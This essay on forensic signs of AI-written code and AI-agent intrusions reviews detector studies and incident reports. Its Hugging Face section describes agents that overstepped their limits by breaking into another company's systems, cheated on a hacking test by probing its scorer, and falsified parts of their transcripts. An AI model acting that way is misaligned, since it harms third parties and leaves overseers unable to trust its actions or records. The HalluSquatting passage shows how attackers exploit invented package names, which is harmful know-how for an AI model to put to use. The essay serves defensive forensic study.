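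Mao and colleagues found only small structural differences between AI and human code in real projects. This may be partly because developers edit what a model gives them. The study also paired AI code with human code of similar length, so it could hardly have found a large difference in length. The direction of the difference also varies by programming language. *code_transformed* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested wrote less complex C and C++ code than people did, but that all of them wrote more complex Python code.

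Different requests probably explain why AI functions can be short while Huntress's script includes five ways of finding a server and Specter includes three methods. A model filling in one function has little room for extras, but fallbacks are useful when it has to produce a whole script that works on an unknown network.

### What preference training adds

After pretraining, developers train a model further on judgements of its answers. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This can make the language model habitually produce anything that raters like, or that tends to accompany what they like.

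People seem to like commented code. In an experiment by Figl and colleagues, 91 participants using a simulated version of Stack Overflow rated code with comments significantly more helpful than code without. Novices preferred comments in blocks to comments scattered between the lines. A beginner who wants to learn from an answer has good reason to want an explanation, but language models also add comments for a criminal who only wants to run the code.

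Reward models can exaggerate such tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favour long answers, lists and technical jargon too strongly, and traced this to patterns in the human choices used to train them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks can also affect a reward model's scores. Both studies concern general text, but the same pressure plausibly produces numbered steps, emojis and decorated section headings in scripts. Counting these features in one model's code before and after preference training would test this directly.

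A reward model may favour answers that sound like a particular language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimated that this resemblance was associated, on average, with about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers, and with 4% to 16% for individual models. The effect looks too small to explain much of the style that investigators notice.

Some developers use a language model instead of human raters, which could make matters worse by turning a mild human preference into a strong or arbitrary one. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts choose between pairs of working Python programs, some of which differed only in how heavily they were commented. When models rated the same pairs, most of them picked the ends of the scale much more often than the experts did. Models also often chose one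 option when they read a description of it and the opposite when they saw the code.

Comments may also help the model itself, since everything it has written so far influences the next token. Pan and colleagues placed comments from stronger models at the start of weaker models' answers. Comments that described a correct solution raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points, and comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8. Training that rewards working code might therefore encourage a model to write a plan in comments first. But models that commented more did not reliably solve more problems, so this is still speculation.

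Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The comments in TuxBot that begin with "Wait" or "Actually" read like such reasoning that somehow ended up in the file. TuxBot's disclaimers about authorised research more likely come from training models not to give harmful answers. The only evidence for either explanation is that the text resembles what such training produces.

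### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training document is correct. They start by turning the model into a judge. The judge sees a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random but plausible errors, and accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If *e* is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong, then

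*error rate of the model's own writing* ≥ 2*e* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and *δ* is one measure of how far off the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is small after pretraining. *V*/*E* is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. So if the judge gets 10% of such statements wrong, at least about 20% of the model's own statements will be false.

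Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A CVE identifier is like a birthday, because nothing about a flaw determines its number. A CVSS score, however, is calculated from the flaw's properties by a formula. A model that invents a score may therefore still give a sensible one if it describes the flaw correctly, and sometimes exactly the score an official body would give.

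Later training could teach models to leave a blank when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

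Extending the argument from exam questions to a script's header is an inference. Tests of coding ability usually run the program and check its output. An invented score of 7.5 in the docstring doesn't affect how the program runs, so these tests neither reward nor penalise it.

### Invented packages and repositories

Package names are the best-measured kind of invented detail, because researchers can check them against public registries. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

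To see whether these were random slips, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same false name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The recurring names fit the explanation given above for the severity score, in which a false entry is the most probable one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports this. When its models always chose the most probable token, 19.3% of their Python packages were still invented, compared with 24.7% under normal settings.

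Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether given packages existed. Three of them were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented. So a model can produce a false name that it would probably reject if asked about it.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) showed how attackers could exploit such guesses. In a technique the researchers call HalluSquatting, an attacker works out which false names models tend to produce, registers them and waits for AI agents to download what is there. Code projects on GitHub have addresses of the form `owner/project`, and users often give an agent only the project's name. The researchers asked six models for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model and project. The models gave a wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the ten projects from 2025 and 0.9% of the time for the five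 from 2013 to 2018.

Spira and colleagues think the difference exists because the older projects were in the training data. They note that the few recent projects a model got right were older than that model's training cutoff. Fame may also contribute, since each of the old projects had more than 180,000 stars (users' bookmarks), while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000.

When the models answered wrongly, they often used the project's name as the owner's name, so a project called "sunflower" was placed at `sunflower/sunflower`. This happened in 40 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project. The guess follows a convention, since many real projects do have such addresses. At other times the models named a real but unrelated owner, or left a placeholder such as "username".

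Arctic Wolf's `import mimikatz` looks like the same kind of error, though an unfamiliar import isn't always invented. Python programmers import `cv2`, for instance, from a package called opencv-python. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) removed 26 names from a list of supposed inventions because they came from correct import statements like this.

### Do newer models invent less?

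Churilov gave the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best models have not improved. Open models have improved a lot. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, had a rate of 4.80%, far below the open-model average of 21.7% in the earlier study.

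The two studies are not quite comparable. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the model which packages were needed. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

Small models still do badly. The 24.7% rate in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* is an average over eight models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. Looking things up helps a lot. The rate fell to 11.5% when the researchers gave the models retrieved information about packages. When Spira and colleagues tested Cursor CLI, a coding agent, 93.4% of the project addresses were correct if the agent had searched the web first, and 0.9% if it had not.

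Agents that search before they write should therefore leave fewer false names. They may still invent severity scores, which none of these studies measured, because a search can't find an official score for an unreported flaw and the header would still have a slot for one.

### Leftovers from the chat product

Some tells, such as the stray `[citation:N]` markers that Arctic Wolf found, come from the product around the model. A chatbot's website typically turns such markers into links, so they show up only when someone copies the raw text. The same model without the search feature would have no pages to cite, and the company could change the marker format without retraining the model.

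Filenames such as those beginning with "deepseek_" may also come from the product, for instance from a website's download button. If Huntress is right, the words "FULLY FIXED" in the title of Huntress's script come from the conversation with the model.

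## Can the record of an intrusion show that an AI agent carried it out?

To find out whether an agent acted on its own, investigators have to look beyond the style of the code and examine which commands the intruder ran, in what order and how fast, and how the intruder responded to surprises.

An agent is a more likely explanation than a script or a person at a keyboard when new commands depend on what the intruder has just learned and arrive faster than a person could compose them. A prewritten script can run hundreds of commands a minute but can only handle situations its author foresaw, while a person can respond to anything but needs time to read, think and type. Another possibility is that a person pastes each result into a chatbot and copies back the next command. Those commands have a model's style, but a person decides whether to run each one.

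### Sysdig's four indicators

On 10 May 2026, an intruder used a known flaw to break into a server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python in a web browser. The intruder collected passwords and keys there and used one of them to fetch a remote-login key from the victim's Amazon cloud account. The intruder then used that key to log in to a gateway machine and copy an internal database. The security company Sysdig recorded the commands, and Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, concluded that an AI agent had composed them as it went along. Clark called this the first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig's researchers had captured.

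Clark accepts that a sophisticated script can run fast and open many connections at once. The case for an agent rests on four features of the commands on the gateway machine.

One possible sign of an AI agent is that the intruder seemed to guess what was in the database. The last command copied six tables, including one called `credential`, although nothing on the gateway identified the application that used them. Clark thought the list resembled the tables of langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but langflow has no `credential` table. A script prepared for a known target would be unlikely to contain that mixture. But the intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables 30 seconds earlier. If that request worked, the intruder didn't need to guess, and a person could have picked the interesting names from the list. The request as Clark prints it has a quoting mistake that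 would make the database return an error, which would mean the names were guesses. But Clark also reports that the intruder obtained the schema, the description of the database's structure, so Sysdig may have introduced the mistake when preparing the report.

Another feature is a comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", at the top of a search for files containing passwords. A prepared script wouldn't need such a note, which suggests that someone or something was choosing the next step during the attack. Clark concedes that a person could type it, but not while connecting from six internet addresses "at sub-second cadence". This argument is weak because the intruder was sending traffic through Cloudflare Workers, and Clark explains elsewhere that Cloudflare automatically routes such traffic through many addresses. The pace wasn't sub-second either. Clark also gives it as one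 block of commands every 10 seconds, and the five blocks printed with their times are 8 to 22 seconds apart. A Chinese speaker pasting commands from a chatbot could have left the same comment.

Clark also argues that the commands were designed to produce output for a machine to read. They put a line of dashes between results, cut long output short, discard error messages and turn off the database program's page-by-page display. These features would help a model that can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but they would also help an ordinary script that saves everything to one file. The pattern is also less consistent than Clark suggests. Clark writes that every command discards its error messages, but the printed database commands do not, and the largest copy, of all six tables, has no length limit.

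Finally, the intruder repeatedly used information that earlier commands had returned. The database password came from a file the intruder had read 13 seconds before, and on Amazon the intruder chose which secret to fetch from a list received 20 seconds earlier. This is useful evidence against a fixed script, although Clark admits that a script with enough logic to read its own output could do the same. It is not evidence against a human intruder, since people who break into computers routinely use the passwords they find.

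The best argument for an agent combines this last feature with the timing. In the gateway phase, which took 113 seconds, the intruder looked around the machine, found the password, asked for the tables and copied the database. The final command is about 200 characters long and came 22 seconds after the one before it. A fast typist could manage that once, but would struggle to do it repeatedly while reading the results. An agent seems more likely than not, but a skilled person with a stock of prepared commands could also have done this, so Clark goes too far in calling the agent's role "unmistakable".

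The rest of the timeline is weaker evidence of an agent. Clark puts the attack at under an hour, but Sysdig's own times give 68 minutes, and The Hacker News reported "a little over an hour". More than an hour of that passed between the start of the search for credentials on the marimo server and their first use on Amazon. The marimo session had ended 48 minutes before that first use. Clark thinks the intruder was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. An agent working alone would have had little reason to wait so long, so a person may well have made the transfer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1670* rightly says only that the attacker "reportedly" used an agent.

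### Example account numbers in a cloud intrusion

Sysdig had already reported an intrusion with more striking oddities. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe an attack on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working credentials in publicly accessible storage and used them to rewrite a small program in the victim's account so that it would create new administrator keys. This took three versions, the first of which targeted a user called `adminGH`, who turned out not to be an administrator.

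The intruder used those keys to try to take over administrator roles in several AWS accounts. Two of the account numbers were 123456789012 and 210987654321, and neither belonged to the victim's organisation. Brucato and Clark thought this was consistent with hallucination.

Copying explains the first number better than invention does. AWS's documentation uses 123456789012 in many of its examples, so the number appears often in models' training data, and anyone who has followed an AWS tutorial has seen it too. The second number is the first reversed, an obvious choice for an example that needs two accounts. Both are therefore more like the example server name in Huntress's script than like an invented package. Nobody would attack these accounts on purpose, but a person could run a script without noticing that it contained them. A third number, which may belong to a real outside account, fits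 neither explanation well.

The intruder also left a script for setting up an expensive machine to train AI models. The script tried to download code from `github.com/anthropic/training-scripts`, which does not exist, and then run a training program from it. Brucato and Clark concluded that a model had written the script. They are probably right, since a person would have little reason to build a script around code they had never seen. But the download line has the comment "if exists" and an instruction to continue if the download fails, so its author allowed that the address might be wrong. The name "anthropic" may have come from the victim, because the script saved its results to one of the victim's storage areas, called `anthropic-staging`.

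One login session was named `claude-session`, but this does not necessarily mean that Claude was running the attack. Brucato and Clark point out that the intruder's session names, which also included `explore`, `escalation` and `pwned`, seemed to describe what each session was for. The intruder went on to use several Claude models through the victim's account, so `claude-session` could refer to that.

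Brucato and Clark also suggest that the intruder used models to make decisions during the attack. Their main evidence is that the intruder took only eight minutes to get from the stolen credentials to a working version of the code, including the search for an administrator to impersonate. That is very fast for a person writing everything by hand, but less surprising for someone who had a coding assistant and already knew this way of gaining privileges, which Brucato and Clark say is documented. The term "AI-assisted" in their title fits the evidence well.

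### Hugging Face and its 17,000 events

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 left a much longer record. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish and that nobody yet knew which model it used. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face matched its own platform logs with logs it had recovered from a machine the agents were using.

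The intruder averaged about 160 actions an hour for four and a half days. A person could not keep this up, but scripts easily could, so the defenders needed evidence that the intruder was making choices.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists several signs of an AI agent: parallel activity, repeated actions, hallucinated material in the logs and attack routes that a human would not choose. iTnews, in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, reports that the intruders kept repeating things that had already worked, probably because parallel copies had lost track of one another. It also reports that skilled moves gave way to malformed or pointless commands.

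Repetition alone would be weak evidence, since a badly written script can also repeat itself. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes 510 files recovered from two public repositories, where the agents had left them over about eight and a half hours. The agents had built the same method of logging in to Hugging Face's cluster at least three times instead of reusing it, and had guessed filenames one after another when a single directory listing would have given the answer. The repeated login work is harder to explain as a faulty script, which would run the same code again, because the intruders wrote new code for a problem they had already solved. Several people working separately might do that, though one competent person would not.

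HiddenLayer could not tell from the files whether the cause was a short memory, sandboxes that reset between runs, or many agents working side by side. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to OpenAI's records, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face had rightly described a swarm, but its later summary still refers to "the agent". The traces on a victim's machines can show that agents were at work without showing how many.

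Human intruders have long hidden their commands on popular public services, where the traffic attracts little attention. According to iTnews, the post-mortem described the agents' use of Hugging Face's own platform to help send commands as especially revealing, because no human would ever have taken that route. That is an exaggeration, though the agents were unusually clumsy in how they did it.

The logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent text. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, calls such material "agent monologues" in an article for the security training organisation SANS. It resembles the comments about "the user" in TuxBot's source code, but Hugging Face's responders found the monologues in the records of the attack itself, which suggests that a model was running during the attack. A person could still have been supervising the model and stepping in occasionally.

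According to iTnews, the post-mortem's contributors advise dismissing malformed commands as routine noise from agents but looking closely at reasoning text, because it suggests that something has leaked from the software around the model. They also accept that these signs may not appear in future attacks, as models improve or experienced people direct them.

### Harmless code that looked like a rootkit

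The agents made the investigation harder, apparently without meaning to. They had scattered code from security exercises around Hugging Face's network. The code was harmless, but it closely resembled rootkits, programs that give an intruder deep control of a computer and hide the intruder's presence. When responders could not tell whether code was harmless or a rootkit, they rebuilt the system. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

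Rebuilding was a sensible way to make the systems safe, but it does not answer the forensic question. Investigators usually assume that an intruder put a file somewhere for a reason. If agents leave behind a lot of material that plays no part in the attack, a suspicious file becomes weaker evidence of what the intruder was trying to do. Rebuilding a machine also destroys any evidence that responders have not already copied. Lee nevertheless argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated.

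Hugging Face used a language model, GLM-5.2, to work through the events and separate real damage from decoy activity, and reports that this took hours instead of days. This risks adding one model's mistakes to another's. Wijk and colleagues faced the same problem with more than a thousand very long transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their record was also incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

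The agents' motive was harder to establish than their autonomy. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Both accounts describe cheating, but the difference was hard for the victim to see. HiddenLayer found nothing in the recovered files that would distinguish the agents' tools from those of an intruder with much broader aims.

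### How the trail led to OpenAI

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that most of the activity came from an unreleased research model and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had wrongly suggested that the agents might be running on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

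OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel the credentials.

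Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's report more cautiously treats the matching credentials as showing only that its agents could have carried out the intrusion. The caution is reasonable, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches: the network name of a server that OpenAI used to distribute software packages to its agents, and the same account on the other company's platform. An unrelated intruder could conceivably have shared one of these details, but is very unlikely to have shared all three.

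None of this evidence concerns style. The monologues and the repeated work persuaded Hugging Face that it was dealing with agents but did not lead it to OpenAI.

### A ransomware attack with a person in charge

In September 2026, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described a criminal who directed AI agents to break into a company's network, whereas nobody had directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The break-in was part of a ransomware attack, in which the attacker demands payment from the victim. The agents mapped the network, searched the company's code for passwords and took control of the system that stored its secrets. This took them less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimated that human teams would need about two weeks.

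Unit 42 describes the network breach as autonomous, but also says the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Both can be true because the agents chose their own commands while working towards a person's goal. Unit 42 does not explain how it determined which decisions were the attacker's, and the commands alone might look much the same whether or not a person approved each new phase.

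Unit 42 observed several signs of AI use. They vary a good deal in what they can prove:

- The intruder called several leading models in parallel. This is direct evidence that models were in use during the attack, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of style.
- Files in Markdown, a simple text format, passed information between agents and from one session to the next. People write Markdown notes too, but a steady exchange of such files suggests that agents were continuing one another's work.
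- The intruder's scripts had interface features that led Unit 42 to conclude with high confidence that a model had written them. That is evidence of authorship only.
- Unit 42 also advises defenders to look for Python caches and paired asset folders. Python creates caches for perfectly ordinary programs, so this sign is weak unless others accompany it.

The agents also left an 80-page technical audit of the victim's security, which listed dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. A person could hardly have written it during a 10-hour attack, so a model almost certainly produced most of the text. But the attacker had told the agent to write it, so the agent didn't decide on its own to document its work. A person who carried out the whole attack by hand could also have given a chatbot their notes and asked for the same document.

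Unit 42 also had the attacker's own account, which few investigators get. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker said that they had used leading models and agent software built for attacks. An extortionist might exaggerate to frighten the victim, but the statement agrees with the calls to the models. Together, the statement and the calls are stronger evidence of autonomous execution than Sysdig had in May.

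### What timing can reveal

Speed comes up in all these cases, but investigators have mostly used it informally, as a feeling that something happened too fast for a person. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing more systematically on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to separate posts that agents made by themselves from posts that people prompted. Moltbook agents built with the OpenClaw software wake up at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts on a fairly even schedule. A person who tells it to post something disrupts that schedule.

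Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average length. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes. The average is 30 minutes, the standard deviation is about 0.7, and the coefficient is about 0.02. Another account leaves gaps of 5, 90, 12 and 13 minutes. The average is again 30 minutes, but the coefficient is about 1.16. On this measure, the first account looks autonomous and the second looks as if a person has been prompting it.

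The method works because Li knew how the agents were scheduled. An agent carrying out an intrusion usually has no such schedule. It acts when the last command has finished and the model has produced the next one, so the gaps between commands vary with the task. Clark printed five blocks of commands with times, and the four gaps between them have a coefficient of about 0.34, but there is no standard to compare this with, and four gaps are too few to support a conclusion.

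Regular timing in an intrusion may even suggest a script rather than a model. In the Hugging Face attack, a small control program on the compromised machines checked for new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI's report. An agent had installed the program, but the program was an ordinary script running on a timer. An analyst who applied the Moltbook rule to its traffic would have mistaken the script for the agent.

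For intrusions, a more useful measure would be how fast the intruder reacts to something nobody could have predicted. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Defenders could adapt these decoys to measure reaction times. For example, a file might explain in plain English that the password is the server's name spelled backwards, followed by the number of words in the sentence. A script that searches for passwords would not follow the explanation, and a person would need perhaps half a minute to work out and type the answer. If the intruder entered the correct password three seconds after opening the file, and did the same with a different puzzle on the next machine, a model would almost certainly be reading the files and acting on them.

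A fast answer would show that a machine took that step without waiting for a person, but not whether a person had chosen the target or was watching. Investigators would need many such steps to show that an agent had carried out most of an intrusion. A slow answer would prove much less, because an agent may wait for a busy model and its operator may add delays.

### Assistance or autonomy?

The evidence that an AI agent acted autonomously is strongest when it shows a model repeatedly reading new results and acting on them during the attack. Features of a finished script or document support only the claim that a model helped make it.

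| Indicator | Where it appeared | Explanation without an autonomous agent | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough comments and error handling | AWS intrusion | A person used a coding assistant, or writes carefully | Assistance |
| Example account numbers, missing repository | AWS intrusion | A person ran a script without checking it | Assistance |
| Long, polished audit | Unit 42's ransomware case | A person gave a chatbot their notes | Assistance |
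| Planning comment among the commands | Sysdig's May case | A person typed it or pasted it from a chatbot | Assistance, and autonomy only weakly |
| Output arranged for a program to read | Sysdig's May case | A script saved its results to a file | Automation |
| Thousands of actions, many addresses | Hugging Face | Scripts and a service that rotates addresses | Automation |
| Results reused within seconds | Sysdig's May case | A script that extracts passwords, or a quick person with prepared commands | Autonomy, if it happens often and the results are unpredictable |
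| Solved problems solved again with new code | Hugging Face | Several people who did not coordinate | Autonomy, probably with several agents |
| Reasoning text in the activity logs | Hugging Face | A person was supervising a model | A model running during the attack |
| Parallel calls to models, notes passed between sessions | Unit 42's ransomware case | A person consulted several models and kept notes | Autonomy in carrying out steps, but not in choosing the goal |

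## How reliable are the tells?

A tell is evidence of AI authorship only to the extent that it is more common in model-written scripts than in human-written ones. Investigators can measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of model-written scripts that have the tell divided by the share of human-written scripts that have it. To estimate the probability that a model wrote a script, they also need the base rate, which is the share of all comparable scripts that models wrote.

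### From a tell to a probability

In an invented example, 90% of model-written scripts contain detailed docstrings, and so do 10% of human-written scripts. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9.

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 scripts, 300 written by models and 700 by people. If 270 of the model-written scripts and 70 of the human-written ones have detailed docstrings, the probability that a model wrote a script with detailed docstrings is 270 out of 340, or about 79%.

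If models wrote only 5% of the scripts, the tell would appear in 45 of the 50 model-written scripts and 95 of the 950 human-written ones. The probability that a script with the tell is model-written would then be 45/140, or about 32%. The tell is as distinctive as before, but a person is the more likely author because people wrote far more of the scripts.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A base rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 27 to 7, which is 79% again.

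The first figure is easy to misread. If 90% of model-written scripts have a certain tell, a script with that tell doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of coming from a model. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming it does the prosecutor's fallacy. The incident reports by Google, AWS and Huntress list tells without giving either percentage, so readers can't calculate that chance from them.

### When a tell is missing

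In the invented example, a script without docstrings would probably be a person's work, because nearly all model-written scripts have them. Real tells can be much rarer. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) flagged any program in which more than 30% of the lines read like ordinary prose instead of code. On their training data, this rule flagged 10.3% of the model-written programs and 0.1% of the human-written ones.

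The test flagged 10.3% of the model-written programs and 0.1% of the human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of about 100. Because the 0.1% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 70 to 200. Even if only 5% of programs were model-written, a flagged program would have roughly an 84% chance of being a model's work. But the other 89.7% of the model-written programs passed, so a pass is weak evidence of human authorship. With a base rate of 30%, it lowers the probability of AI authorship only to 28%.

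These numbers may overstate how well the rule works, since Yotkova and colleagues chose the 30% threshold using the same data. They also excluded programs with no prose-like lines from the averages that guided their choice, and it is unclear whether the two percentages exclude them too. If they do, the rule catches an even smaller share of model-written code.

Most model-written malware probably won't contain a tell like TuxBot's comments about "the user". A tell may also be missing because the code was compiled or later edited, because the particular model doesn't tend to produce it, or because somebody removed it on purpose. The absence of tells is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote a script.

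### Several tells at once

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two tells is justified only if the tells are independent of each other, given who or what wrote the script. If detailed docstrings and tidy formatting each have a likelihood ratio of 9 and meet this condition, their combined ratio is 81. With a base rate of 5%, a script with both tells would then have an 81% chance of being a model's work, compared with 32% for docstrings alone.

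Multiplying is correct only if the tells are independent among human-written scripts and also among model-written ones. Docstrings and neat formatting don't meet that condition. A person who writes docstrings probably also formats code neatly, perhaps out of habit from a job with strict coding rules, and someone who copies a well-made template gets both.

Suppose 60% of the human-written scripts with docstrings are also tidy, compared with 95% of the model-written ones (these figures are also invented). Tidy formatting then multiplies the odds by only 95/60, or about 1.6. The combined ratio is about 14, and the probability is about 43%. If every script with docstrings were also tidy, tidiness would add no evidence.

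The docstrings, help menus and colour class in Google's zero-day case all belong to the same textbook style, so together they are closer to one tell than to three. A false severity score would add more evidence, because programmers who write neat code are no more likely than others to get scores wrong.

Analysts can also mislead themselves by searching for tells without a fixed list. If there are 20 possible tells, each present in 10% of human-written scripts and independent of the others, then 88% of human-written scripts will have at least one. An analyst who looks for anything that resembles AI output will therefore nearly always find something, even in a human-written script. It would help to write the list beforehand and report which tells were absent.

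### How accurate are automatic detectors?

Researchers have measured error rates for automatic detectors, which learn from labelled samples to distinguish human code from model code. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged samples that models wrote, and recall is the share of model-written samples that the detector flagged. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human code and model code.

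The best detectors are nearly perfect on familiar code. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million samples in seven programming languages, including output from 43 models and human code from general software, programming contests and research projects. Their larger detector averaged 0.99 at telling human from model code, with each group weighted by its size.

A detector's score depends on whether it was trained on the kind of code it is tested on. When Orel and colleagues trained a detector only on contest solutions, it scored 0.98 on other contest solutions and 0.50 on general software. One trained only on JavaScript scored 0.69 on Python.

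Detectors also seem less reliable on code from unfamiliar models. CoDet-M4, an earlier detector, was trained on C++, Java and Python code from five small models. On Droid's samples in those languages it scored between 0.56 and 0.61, and after retraining on Droid's data it scored at least 0.98. Because its original training covered the same languages, the low scores must have come from the new models, the new kinds of code or both.

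ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13* competition deliberately tested this weakness. Its announcement described "strong out-of-distribution shifts", meaning that the test code would differ from the training code. Teams received 500,000 contest programs for training, 91% in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test added five more languages, as well as research and production code.

A detector's performance on familiar code is almost no guide to its performance elsewhere. In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) adapted a large language model that scored 0.996 on held-out contest programs but 0.789 on the test. A smaller model with the same training fell from 0.991 to 0.450. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) limited the drop by also training on altered copies of each program, such as copies with all the names replaced by generic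 ones.

Yotkova and colleagues' entry is the most relevant to forensic work because it relied on measurable tells. They started with about 30 measurements and found only two consistently useful: the share of lines that are comments, and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. A simple classifier using both scored 0.656, and a few extra rules raised this to 0.674. One rule flagged any line containing only the name of a programming language, which models put at the top of a code block in a chat. Comments therefore contain some information about authorship, but much too little to settle a single case.

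Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that their detector's score depended heavily on how probable it had to rate machine authorship before flagging a program. With a threshold of 50%, it scored 0.48, which is no better than guessing. When it flagged only programs rated at 100%, it scored 0.698 and came tenth of 81 in the unofficial ranking. On unfamiliar code, the probabilities a detector gives may be unrelated to how often it is right.

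| Entry | Method | Familiar code | Test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Small code model | – | 0.305 |
| Yotkova and colleagues | Two measurements of comments, plus simple rules | – | 0.674 |
| Skurla and colleagues | Adapted language model, very high threshold | – | 0.698 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | Adapted large language model | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Chauhan and Nur | Small code model trained on altered copies | 0.993 | 0.845 |

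Even 0.845 is less impressive than it sounds. Chauhan and Nur's detector flagged 94% of the model-written test code but also 24% of the human-written code. (Their reported overall accuracy of 89% does not fit these figures, so one of the numbers may be wrong.) Model-written code is thus about 3.9 times as likely to be flagged as human-written code. If models wrote 5% of programs, a flagged program would have only a 17% chance of being model-written.

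Another entry, *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026), did much worse. It caught 88% of the model-written code, but only 22% of the code it flagged was model-written.

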